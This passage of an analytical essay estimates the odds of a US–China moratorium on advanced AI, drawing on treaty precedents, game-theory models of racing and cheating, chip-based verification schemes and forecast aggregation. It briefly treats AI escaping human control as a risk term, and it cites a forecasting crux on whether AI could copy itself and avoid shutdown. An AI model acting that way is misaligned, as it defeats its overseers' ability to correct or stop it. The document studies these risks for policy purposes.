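Scher and colleagues base verification on the concentrated chip supply, a bottleneck that germ weapons never had. Miailhe estimates that the United States has about 75% of global AI computing capacity and China has 15%, so an agreement between the two governments would cover roughly 90% of it. These advantages may not last, since Scher and colleagues expect hardware to spread and the bottlenecks to loosen over time.

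Rivals might also share a fear of losing control of advanced AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, observe that a loss of control threatens the developer as much as its competitor, whereas a nuclear weapon mainly threatens the other side. A country that came to believe this would have a reason to stop development even if its rival continued.

The Soviet germ programme does not fit this argument well. Pathogens also endanger the people who make them, as the deaths in Sverdlovsk showed, yet the programme continued for another decade. Soviet leaders presumably thought they could contain the danger. AI developers who think the same about their own systems will not share the fear, however well founded it is. Creating that shared fear would take something that convinced both governments at once, as the ozone hole did.

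### Harder than the Cold War?

An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggested that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. There is a strong case for this view. Two governments owned nearly all the warheads, which were physical objects with no commercial use, whereas private companies own AI, its uses are mostly civilian, and experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz lists similar differences among the standard criticisms of the nuclear analogy.

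Kluth argues in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that rivals who face the same choice many times can learn to cooperate, as the superpowers eventually did through deterrence. He compares the AI race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

The AI race is unstable, as Kluth says, but so was the Cold War when arms control began, just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. They doubt that a broad AI agreement will come before the major powers have a similar understanding of what stability in AI would mean. On their account, an agreement on AI is hard to reach now for some of the same reasons that one on nuclear weapons was in 1946, and those conditions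 can change.

Another reply is that governments can start with something easier than a halt. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* sets out Amodei's ranking of possible deals with China. He thinks a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons is the most feasible, then testing of models before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban did something similar when they left out underground tests to save the rest of the treaty. But the partial ban reduced the pressure for a full one, and a treaty banning all tests was not ready for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

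Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds, arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI and that radical plans such as Baruch's widen the range of ideas governments will consider. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a period when leaders seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive. These are good reasons to study the history, but they don't provide a probability that an AI moratorium would succeed.

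### Adjusting the base rate

Suppose two forecasters start from the seven international attempts and adjust the odds for each way an AI moratorium differs from them. Their adjustment factors are made up, because no one has measured the real ones.

| Difference from past cases | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | × ½ | × ½ |
| Speed of development | × ½ | × 1 |
| Software is hard to see | × ½ | × ½ |
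| Concentrated chip supply | × 2 | × 2 |
| Fear shared by rivals | × 2 | × 4 |
| Combined | × ½ | × 2 |

The sceptic lowers the strict base rate of 14% to 8%, and the optimist raises it to 25%. Starting from the generous rate of 43%, the sceptic reaches 27% and the optimist 60%. If the sceptic also assumes one forgotten failure for each remembered attempt, the sceptic's 8% drops to about 4%. The two disagree on only two of the five differences, and by no more than a factor of two on either.

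Multiplying the factors may also count the same evidence twice, because some of them are related. Software is hard to see and chips can be counted, and both facts affect whether inspectors can catch cheating. Rapid progress could also be what makes both governments afraid. A forecaster might do better to adjust each of the four steps separately, because the precedents failed at different steps. Baruch's plan failed at adoption, the germ weapons ban at compliance, and the first test moratorium at duration. The forecaster could lower the odds of adoption because AI is commercially valuable, and the odds of compliance because research can be hidden.

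## Models of whether states would agree and comply

Some researchers study governments' incentives rather than their record of keeping past treaties. They ask what two rival governments would gain by halting AI development, what each could gain by cheating, and what inspectors would have to check. Nearly all of their results are conditional. They find, for example, that a moratorium would hold if both governments were afraid enough of losing control of AI, or if monitoring were cheap enough. Hardly anyone estimates the chance that those conditions will arise, so a finding that a moratorium is feasible does not mean it is likely.

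### A race between two states

Critics of a moratorium often say that each country would be better off racing, whatever the other did. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this case by noting that the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after the October 2025 statement calling for a ban. Roussel and colleagues test the claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

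Their model has two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard. Each chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence escapes control. A state that pauses takes no such risk. For each state there are three possible results:

- It wins safely, which is worth 1.
- Its rival wins safely, which is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, and it runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
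- Somebody's superintelligence escapes control, which is worth −C to both states.

The chance of winning depends on the size of the Frontrunner's lead and on how much luck matters. Two equal states that behave alike each win half the time. At the lower of the two luck settings in the paper (σ = 0.1), a state that races against an equal but pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Applying the formulas to equal states in a winner-takes-all race gives these average payoffs:

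| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

For example, when C is 3, racing against a rival that pauses is worth 0.82 × (0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3) = 0.33.

If C is 1, the critics are right. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. If C is 3, each state does best by matching its rival. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both stable, and the result depends on whether the two governments trust each other. If C is 10, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

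A state will match its rival's pause when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both behave alike. For the equal states above, this gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A similar formula gives about 8.9 as the point at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. A threshold of 1.6 is low. A government only has to dislike an uncontrolled superintelligence 1.6 times as much as it would like to win the race, and anyone who expects human extinction would choose a far larger number.

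A Laggard is harder to persuade. If the Frontrunner's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, the Laggard matches a pause only once C reaches about 3.6, because a pause leaves it almost certain to lose. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual pause is easiest between exact equals, although they write that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are neck and neck. If the formulas are right, Chinese companies make a deal more likely by catching up. The model's Laggard never catches up during a pause, so the model leaves out the motive Scott Alexander sees for China, which is to gain time.

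The model's biggest weakness is its definition of "pause". When both states pause, one of them still gets a superintelligence, with no risk and no penalty for the delay. The 0.50 in the table is a 50% chance of getting it. Two governments would accept this much more easily than a halt that might last decades with no winner. The game also has only one round, so it can't show how long a pause would last.

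The results also depend heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers about catastrophes in general. They put the usual median forecast for human extinction at about 5%. If racing gave the same head start at a 5% risk, equal states would match each other's pause only once C reached 6.8 instead of 1.6. They also treat σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and find that greater uncertainty favours pausing. But one state always wins in their equations, so σ actually measures how little a head start helps. Doubling σ lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

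### From public concern to a "likelihood"

Roussel and colleagues then argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely. They reason that governments act on the perceived harm of losing control, which is rising, so states must be moving towards the threshold. As evidence they cite the open letters of 2023, a YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's Bletchley Park summit, and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024.

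This is decent evidence that people were worried. It's much weaker evidence about the odds of a moratorium, because the model gives a threshold but no probability. In the model, a government whose C rises from 0.3 to 0.9 keeps racing as before. Nobody has measured C for any government, so we don't know how far away the threshold is. Even past 1.6, mutual racing stays stable until C reaches 8.9.

Both polls date from 2023, so they also don't show a trend, and the public opinion evidence covers only Americans. A mutual pause requires China to meet its threshold too, and that threshold is the higher one if China is the Laggard. The government actions on the list required little of governments compared with a halt, and President Trump has since revoked Biden's order.

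Events since the paper came out in May 2026 support its argument better than its own evidence does. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training, and Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue. The paper is probably right about the direction of change, so a forecaster could reasonably raise the odds of adoption a little, but would have to judge how much because the model doesn't produce a figure. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a ban.

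### How long an agreement could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether two governments that had paused would want to stay paused. The scenario starts when the leading country has an AI that can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, that country needs another 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rival is six months behind, and each country's compute doubles every six months. Going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 18 months, the six-month lag and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes them as illustrative inputs, not estimates.

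The follower gets 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The simulation gives these chances of a global catastrophe if nobody cheats:

| Scenario | Main case | If the follower's AI stays dangerous until it finishes too | Slower, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
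| Both race | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone, for about 12 months | 29% | 94% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 79% | 26.1% |

The fall from 29% to 6.7% comes almost entirely from the extra year, not from acting together. A mutual pause of 12 months gives 27%, only slightly better than pausing alone. Reciprocity matters because it lets both countries pause for more than 12 months, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead.

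Two assumptions produce most of the improvement. Gan assumes that safety research keeps progressing steadily while capability is paused, so that a year of it at the normal pace cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If researchers can learn less than that from existing models, a longer pause achieves less. In the main case, Gan also assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect the world. Without that assumption, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The length of the pause and the level of compliance are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from a guess about what the winner would do.

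Slowing only the leading state's companies can make things worse. Gan models a rule that caps the risk these companies may take each month. In the model, the rule lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the global danger from 80% to 97%. This happens because the leader slows down most near the end, when the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage.

The "clock" of the title concerns cheating. Each government gets 2.5 for a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 for cheating without an answer from the other side, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for sitting still while the rival races. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the result is an open race. With a probability p of catching it, cheating is worth

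3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p

which falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when p is about 32%.

Inspectors have to catch a country that cheats before it overtakes the other. If the follower started a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader. But countries keep building data centres during the pause, so a programme that starts later has more compute. One started after a year would need 8.6 months, and one started after two years 5.7 months, even though neither country's models have improved. When inspectors have half as long to catch the programme, they must monitor about twice as intensively to keep a 32% chance of doing so. By month 18.9 the monitoring costs as much as either country gains from the pause, and after that both would rather race than pay for it.

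A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but cheating would still succeed about two times in three. Few defence ministries would accept that risk. Even if both governments spent their entire gain from the pause on monitoring, cheating that started on the first day would succeed about half the time (e^(−12 × 1.5 ÷ 27) = 0.51). Gan's model also leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military and commercial secrets, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason why arms control is rare. METR ran into this problem at Anthropic even though it had been invited.

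The date of 18.9 months is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to Gan's main example | When the pause pays for both countries |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after a finding | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
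| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | Until month 25.5 |
| The takeoff takes 36 months | Until month 19.1 |
| Payoffs use the simulation's own risks (75% at full speed) | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |
| Payoffs use the simulation's own risks (25% at full speed) | Until month 0.1 |

The last two rows most undermine the 18.9-month result. In the main example Gan gives an open race a 40% chance of catastrophe, half the simulation's 80%. At 80%, the race is so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody until safety research has made a race more survivable. If the full-speed risk is only 25%, a pause is worth too little to justify the cost of monitoring and ends within days. The 18.9 months therefore depend on the chosen values and costs, and Gan says no evidence guides two of them, the values countries place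 on survival and on strategic control.

Other choices make the model's timeline too short. Gan counts cheating as a success once the follower passes the paused leader. But in the simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause still loses, because the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

Gan differs from Roussel and colleagues on whether rivals should be evenly matched. In the game that Roussel and colleagues analyse, a lead makes the Laggard less willing to sign. In Gan's model, a lead gives the other side time to respond to cheating, and an agreement between near equals ends sooner or never starts. The results are compatible because signing and complying are different steps. As China closes the gap, a forecaster might therefore raise the odds of adoption slightly and lower the odds of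 compliance.

Gan wrote partly to test the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. That 60-month pause is more than three times as long as Gan's main example supports. Cheaper monitoring, shared safety research or anything that stopped the growth of compute would lengthen the pause the example supports.

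### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last far longer than Plan A's. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues believe their draft's limits on training, chips and research would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented them today. They admit that the political will is absent, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding ones as governments become more worried. A version of their proposal without the treaty text appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

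They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The halt they propose would end when certain conditions were met, such as the alignment field having a years-long record of solving its problems. They do not promise that the agreement would survive until then. It could fail if a country outside it built superintelligence or a member did so secretly, and they say it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work.

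The draft's limits on research, its least popular part, are needed mainly to make the moratorium last. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large every year to keep the same protection, and the draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to one in about two and a half years. Chip controls alone would therefore work for years, but a moratorium lasting decades would also require slowing the research.

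The strongest objection is that nobody has shown how to verify the research limits. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines promising software that would inspect activity on monitored chips and flag banned research. Because running existing models takes relatively few chips, this check would give high confidence only if inspectors covered virtually every relevant cluster in the world. Companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything would be very hard.

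AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes another way to check compliance, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier companies, with physical access and permission to read messages, work logs and code. Such inspectors could probably enforce fine-grained limits, including a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. That would reduce the technical problem considerably, but it would give each country's companies and spies a reason to resist. Jeremie Harris's doubts about verifying a Chinese halt, which he expressed to Shapira, may apply less to on-site inspectors. Whether a halt is verifiable "now" depends largely on how much intrusion the two governments would accept.

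How early governments stop AI development also affects how long a halt can last. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that each new model speeds up work on the next, so the last fifth of the progress towards dangerous capabilities takes less time than the fifth before it. The higher the level at which development stops, the less time other countries have to react if somebody restarts. This favours the draft's low training threshold but conflicts with Amodei's view that a pause is more useful with today's more capable models.

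### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper proposing a different kind of halt. Governments would require factories to stop making chips that can train frontier models and to make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing, approved models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Older chips would go out of service as the new ones replaced them. People could keep using AI, but a company that ignored the agreement would eventually have no chips to train on.

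In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, conclude that a global pause is feasible and sustainable. In the English version, published by Mint, they say a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Their case for feasibility rests on the supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German firm for its mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. It argues that because there are so few suppliers, governments could halt production altogether in the worst case.

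The scale of frontier training would also make violations easier to detect. Fithian, a statistician, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. He says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Governments would only need to notice something the size of a large data centre doing prohibited work for months, not every small experiment.

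The proposal would also slow the shrinking of the response time in Gan's model, which happens mainly because compute keeps growing during the pause. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, catching up would take it as long in the second year as on the first day. Gan's model takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't include a halt in chip production.

But efficiency would keep improving during the halt. Scher and colleagues' threefold yearly gain is nearly as fast as the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Gan assumes. With a threefold gain each year, a model like Astra would take the equivalent of about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. This is the strongest objection to a ten-year estimate. The gains would probably slow, because researchers discover better methods partly by running large experiments, and the pause would confine those to internationally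 supervised sites. Nobody knows by how much they would slow. A halt on chip production without limits on research seems more likely to work for several years than for a decade, though that is still much longer than Gan's 18.9 months.

The first few years would also be difficult because, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), new chips are considerably easier to track than those that companies have already sold. The proposal covers new chips, but old ones would stay in use until the new ones replace them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that new AI hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer still to displace what is already installed. Until then, a hardwired pause would need a census of existing chips and inspections of how people use them, much like the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Fithian thinks the census is manageable because companies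 declare expensive equipment to tax authorities, but he concedes that the verification tools are unfinished.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday respond to the objection that the United States and China would cheat by arguing that the two would face the same choice repeatedly, so a government that cheated would lose the future benefits of cooperation. This argument is reasonable, and Gan also thinks repetition could make an agreement easier. But it depends on leaders caring about benefits ten years away, and the three list impatience in Washington and Beijing among their caveats.

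"Feasible" has a narrow meaning here. Holliday, a philosopher, told Nautilus that the group studied only a plan in which both countries already want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. He said political willingness may be the hardest part but could change within months if AI caused more disruption. The group therefore assumed that the countries would adopt a halt and estimated how long it could last.

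### What a forecaster can take from a model

Forecasters can use these models to help estimate the chance that states comply with a moratorium once they have adopted it, and the chance that it lasts. These are the middle steps of the chain, where markets and precedents offer the least evidence. To get a probability, forecasters also have to judge how likely the models' inputs are, which the modellers did not do.

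Suppose, using invented weights, that a forecaster gives a 25% chance that monitoring costs half as much as in Gan's main example, a 50% chance that it costs the same, and a 25% chance that it costs twice as much. There would then be a 75% chance that a pause is worthwhile for both countries at the start and at month 12, because it would be worthwhile in the first two cases. At month 24 the chance would fall to 25%, because a pause would be worthwhile only in the first case.

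In Gan's game, a pause can collapse even when it would be better for everyone. Mutual racing remains stable because a government that expects its rival to race will race too. If the forecaster gives the two governments an 80% chance of trusting each other enough, the chance of compliance through the first year is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, and through the second year 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%. So if states have kept the moratorium for one year, the chance that it lasts two is 20 ÷ 60, or about one in three.

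The weights should describe a world in which the two governments have signed. Governments that had signed would probably be more frightened than today's, or have cheaper inspections, so a forecaster who uses present conditions will underestimate the chance of compliance. On the other hand, neither game includes elections or lobbying. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party may put its own short-term interests ahead of the country's, and an American president can serve at most eight years in a row, which is shorter than a hardwired pause.

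Gan's example covers a pause of only 36 months, so it gives no figure for a goal of ten years or more. A forecaster would have to start from the hardwired pause and Scher and colleagues' treaty. Their designers describe what could last a decade or longer but give no odds. The forecaster could reasonably put the chance of lasting ten years well below the chance of lasting two, and raise it if the agreement limited both chip production and research.

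## Why the estimates differ, and how far they can be trusted

Published odds of a halt to advanced AI run from about one in ten million to 50%. The 50% is the top of a range that Matthew Barnett gave in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), and the one in ten million comes from a commenter who was arguing with him online. The estimates differ partly because the two were answering different questions, and partly because the commenter treated ten governments' decisions as independent.

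Barnett estimated the chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years. He set no deadline and did not require every country to take part. The commenter estimated the chance that ten governments, counting the European Union as one, would all decide to pause.

Estimates of a moratorium differ for five reasons:

| Source of the difference | Example |
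|---|---|
| Event | For 2035, Metaculus forecasters gave 25% to the US and China joining an AI treaty and 40% to their signing one |
| Deadline | They gave 16% to joining one by 2030 and 25% by 2035 |
| Condition | The AI Pathways workshop gave US compute limits 30% after a moderate AI disaster and 10% without one |
| Beliefs about AI | Scott Alexander expects the point of no return around 2040, while Zvi Mowshowitz thinks 2027 is realistic |
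| Beliefs about politics | Jeremie Harris thinks the US Senate rules out a treaty, while Sam Altman thinks one page would do |

Restating the forecasts so that they cover the same event, deadline and conditions can remove some of the differences between them, but not those that come from disagreements about AI or about governments.

### Matching the event and the deadline

Alexander gives a 40% chance of a well-designed US–China pause before the point of no return. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect at the start of 2028. Alexander's estimate covers about 14 years, which at a constant rate is 3.6% a year (1 − 0.6^(1/14)), or about 10% over the three years the market covered. Comparing the two estimates over the same three years reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to about 5.

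The two estimates still cover different events, because Alexander counts an agreed slowdown as well as a complete stop. If half of the pauses he has in mind stopped large training runs, his figure would fall to about 5%, the same as the market's. That share is a guess, and he also excludes badly designed deals that would count in the market. Still, the two estimates differ little after this adjustment.

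A calculation like this relies on a guess about how someone would have answered a different question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs forecasting tournaments, describes a 2023 project that put different questions to the same people, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30% respectively.

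The worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' on the original question, but less than 1.5 times theirs on the broader one. Much of the original gap was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. That is still a large disagreement for anyone deciding what to do this century, and answers to the broader question mostly don't show it.

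Wording can change a forecast even when the event barely changes. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For every occupation, the date was 2116, although occupations are more or less made of tasks. The answer format also mattered. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away. Nearly all the questions about a moratorium ask for a probability by a fixed date, the format that produced the later forecasts. If the same effect applies to politics, the odds on the platforms are somewhat too low, although Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

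Very low probability estimates are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey on extinction risk in which members of the public who answered in odds ("1 in X") gave risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the answer format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested how much less.

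Estimates can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* presented one result as a plain probability, although the question had asked what share of the panel would agree with a statement. The institute corrected the error after readers noticed it.

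### Matching the condition

Forecasters who disagree overall sometimes agree once they share an assumption about the future. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of 8 AI specialists and 10 superforecasters. The two groups' forecasts of a threefold speed-up in AI progress moved closer together, to medians of 20.5% and 18%, when both assumed that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects.

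The narrowing isn't always so clear. Hadshar describes conditional questions that some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered later. The superforecasters' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and the experts' was 2%. When both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the figures rose to 1% and 6%. The experts' figure fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap in percentage points nearly tripled, so whether the two groups converged depends on the measure used.

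A severe AI accident is the obvious condition for forecasters to share when estimating the chance of a moratorium. More than 70% of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* believe a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent by 2035, and they thought the same of a binding treaty. They agree on the direction of the effect, but "more coherent" could mean much less than a halt. No published survey appears to have asked experts and superforecasters for the chance of a moratorium given an accident, so nobody knows whether their estimates would agree.

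### Disagreements that survive

The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 project spent eight weeks trying to understand each other. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the worried group's median forecast had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

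The remaining differences were about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the record of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and were readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar body would report that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

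Two people with the same views of the US and Chinese governments can also draw different conclusions from the same timeline. If both expect dangerous AI within two years, one may think governments will soon have a strong reason to stop, while the other may think they won't have time to stop.

Barnett and the commenter disagree about politics. Barnett expects every relevant country to regulate AI and expects public concern to grow roughly as fast as the systems improve. The commenter thinks governments want AGI as early as possible and won't change their minds without direct evidence that it is dangerous. Events in 2026 have partly matched Barnett's expectations. The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI, but neither has limited training.

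Even a well-informed expert would be unsure whether a moratorium would succeed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts of AI's progress and effects to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts of an international agreement would presumably be no more certain.

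### Ten governments at 20% each

The commenter gave each of the ten governments a 20% chance of deciding to pause and multiplied:

0.20^10 = 0.0000001, or about one in ten million

This is correct only if the decisions are independent, so that learning China had agreed would not change your estimate for the United States. Another commenter replied that the decisions are highly correlated. Every government can see the same facts about how hard AI is to control, and most have similar reasons to fear losing control of it.

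A common-cause model shows how much this matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 15% chance of a shared shock, such as an accident that frightens every government at once. After the shock, each government agrees to pause with probability 90%. To keep each government's overall chance at 20%, its chance without a shock must be

(0.20 − 0.15 × 0.90) ÷ 0.85 = 0.076, or about 7.6%

The chance that all ten agree is then

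0.15 × 0.90^10 + 0.85 × 0.076^10 = 0.052, or about 5%

Each government still stands at 20%, exactly as the commenter assumed, but the joint probability is about half a million times higher.

| Governments that must all agree | If independent | With a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.2% |

If governments decide independently, a large coalition is extremely unlikely. If a shared shock influences them all, going from two governments to ten reduces the probability of agreement by only a little over half. If all we know is that each government has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree could be anywhere from zero to 20%, since all ten can't agree more often than any one of them does.

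A shock would also not be enough to guarantee a moratorium. In the model, all ten governments agree after the shock only 35% of the time, because each has a 90% chance of agreeing and all ten must do so. Someone who assumed that a disaster would bring every government to agreement might therefore put the chance of a moratorium too high, at 15%, which is the chance of the shock itself. The result is also very sensitive to the 90% figure. If each government had a 70% chance of agreeing after the shock, and its overall chance stayed at 20%, the overall chance of all ten agreeing would be only 0.4%.

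A shock may also push governments in different directions. Even in the AI Pathways workshop's story of a successful pause, which Aldred recounts, China holds out after the shock until its access to chips is at stake. The sceptical commenter argued that each government that pauses increases the reward for the one that doesn't, and that a lone holdout might win everything. If that is right, the last government to decide could be the hardest to persuade, even after a disaster. The commenter was right to worry about holdouts, but that doesn't justify an estimate of one in ten million.

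Multiplying a chain of probabilities tends to give a low estimate, even when it is done carefully. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in their 2023 paper on transformative AGI, multiplied ten conditional probabilities of between 16% and 95% and got 0.4%. They warn that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". They tell readers to check that each step is conditioned on the earlier ones, which the commenter failed to do, and to look for parallel routes to the same result, which a single chain leaves out.

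Barnett describes three such routes to a long halt. Governments could ban advanced AI, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to phase it out. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody builds it, which he compares to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990. If each route had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 14%. His examples are all national, though, so a global moratorium would need several countries to follow one of these routes around the same time.

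### Combining several forecasts

Suppose four people answer the same question about a moratorium and give 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. A single summary figure could reasonably be 14% (the mean), 7.5% (the median) or 7.3% (the geometric mean of the odds).

The mean of the four forecasts is (1 + 5 + 10 + 40) ÷ 4 = 14%. The median is 7.5%, halfway between the two middle forecasts. To find the geometric mean of odds, we first convert the probabilities to odds of 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 2 to 3. The fourth root of their product is 0.079, which converts back to a probability of 0.079 ÷ 1.079 = 7.3%.

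The mean is the right choice if you think one of the four people understands the matter but can't tell which. Each then has a 25% chance of being the one to follow, which gives a probability of 14%. Grace and colleagues did something similar when they fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the four individual scores. But the person at 40% contributes 40 of the 56 points in the sum, so one high estimate can largely determine the result.

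The median makes sense when some answers may be careless, or when a few people may be answering to promote a cause. Metaculus uses a version of it. If the person who answered 40% switched to 90%, the median would not move, which is a fault if they switched because they had learned something important.

The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who are about equally skilled and whose estimates differ by large multiples. It also gives the same result whether you pool the forecasts before or after updating them on news that should multiply everyone's odds by the same amount. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. If all four people double their odds, their mean rises from 14% to 21.7%, but doubling the odds of the original mean gives 24.6%.

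| Method | 1%, 5%, 10%, 40% | With the 1% replaced by one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 13.8% |
| Median | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.3% | 0.4% |

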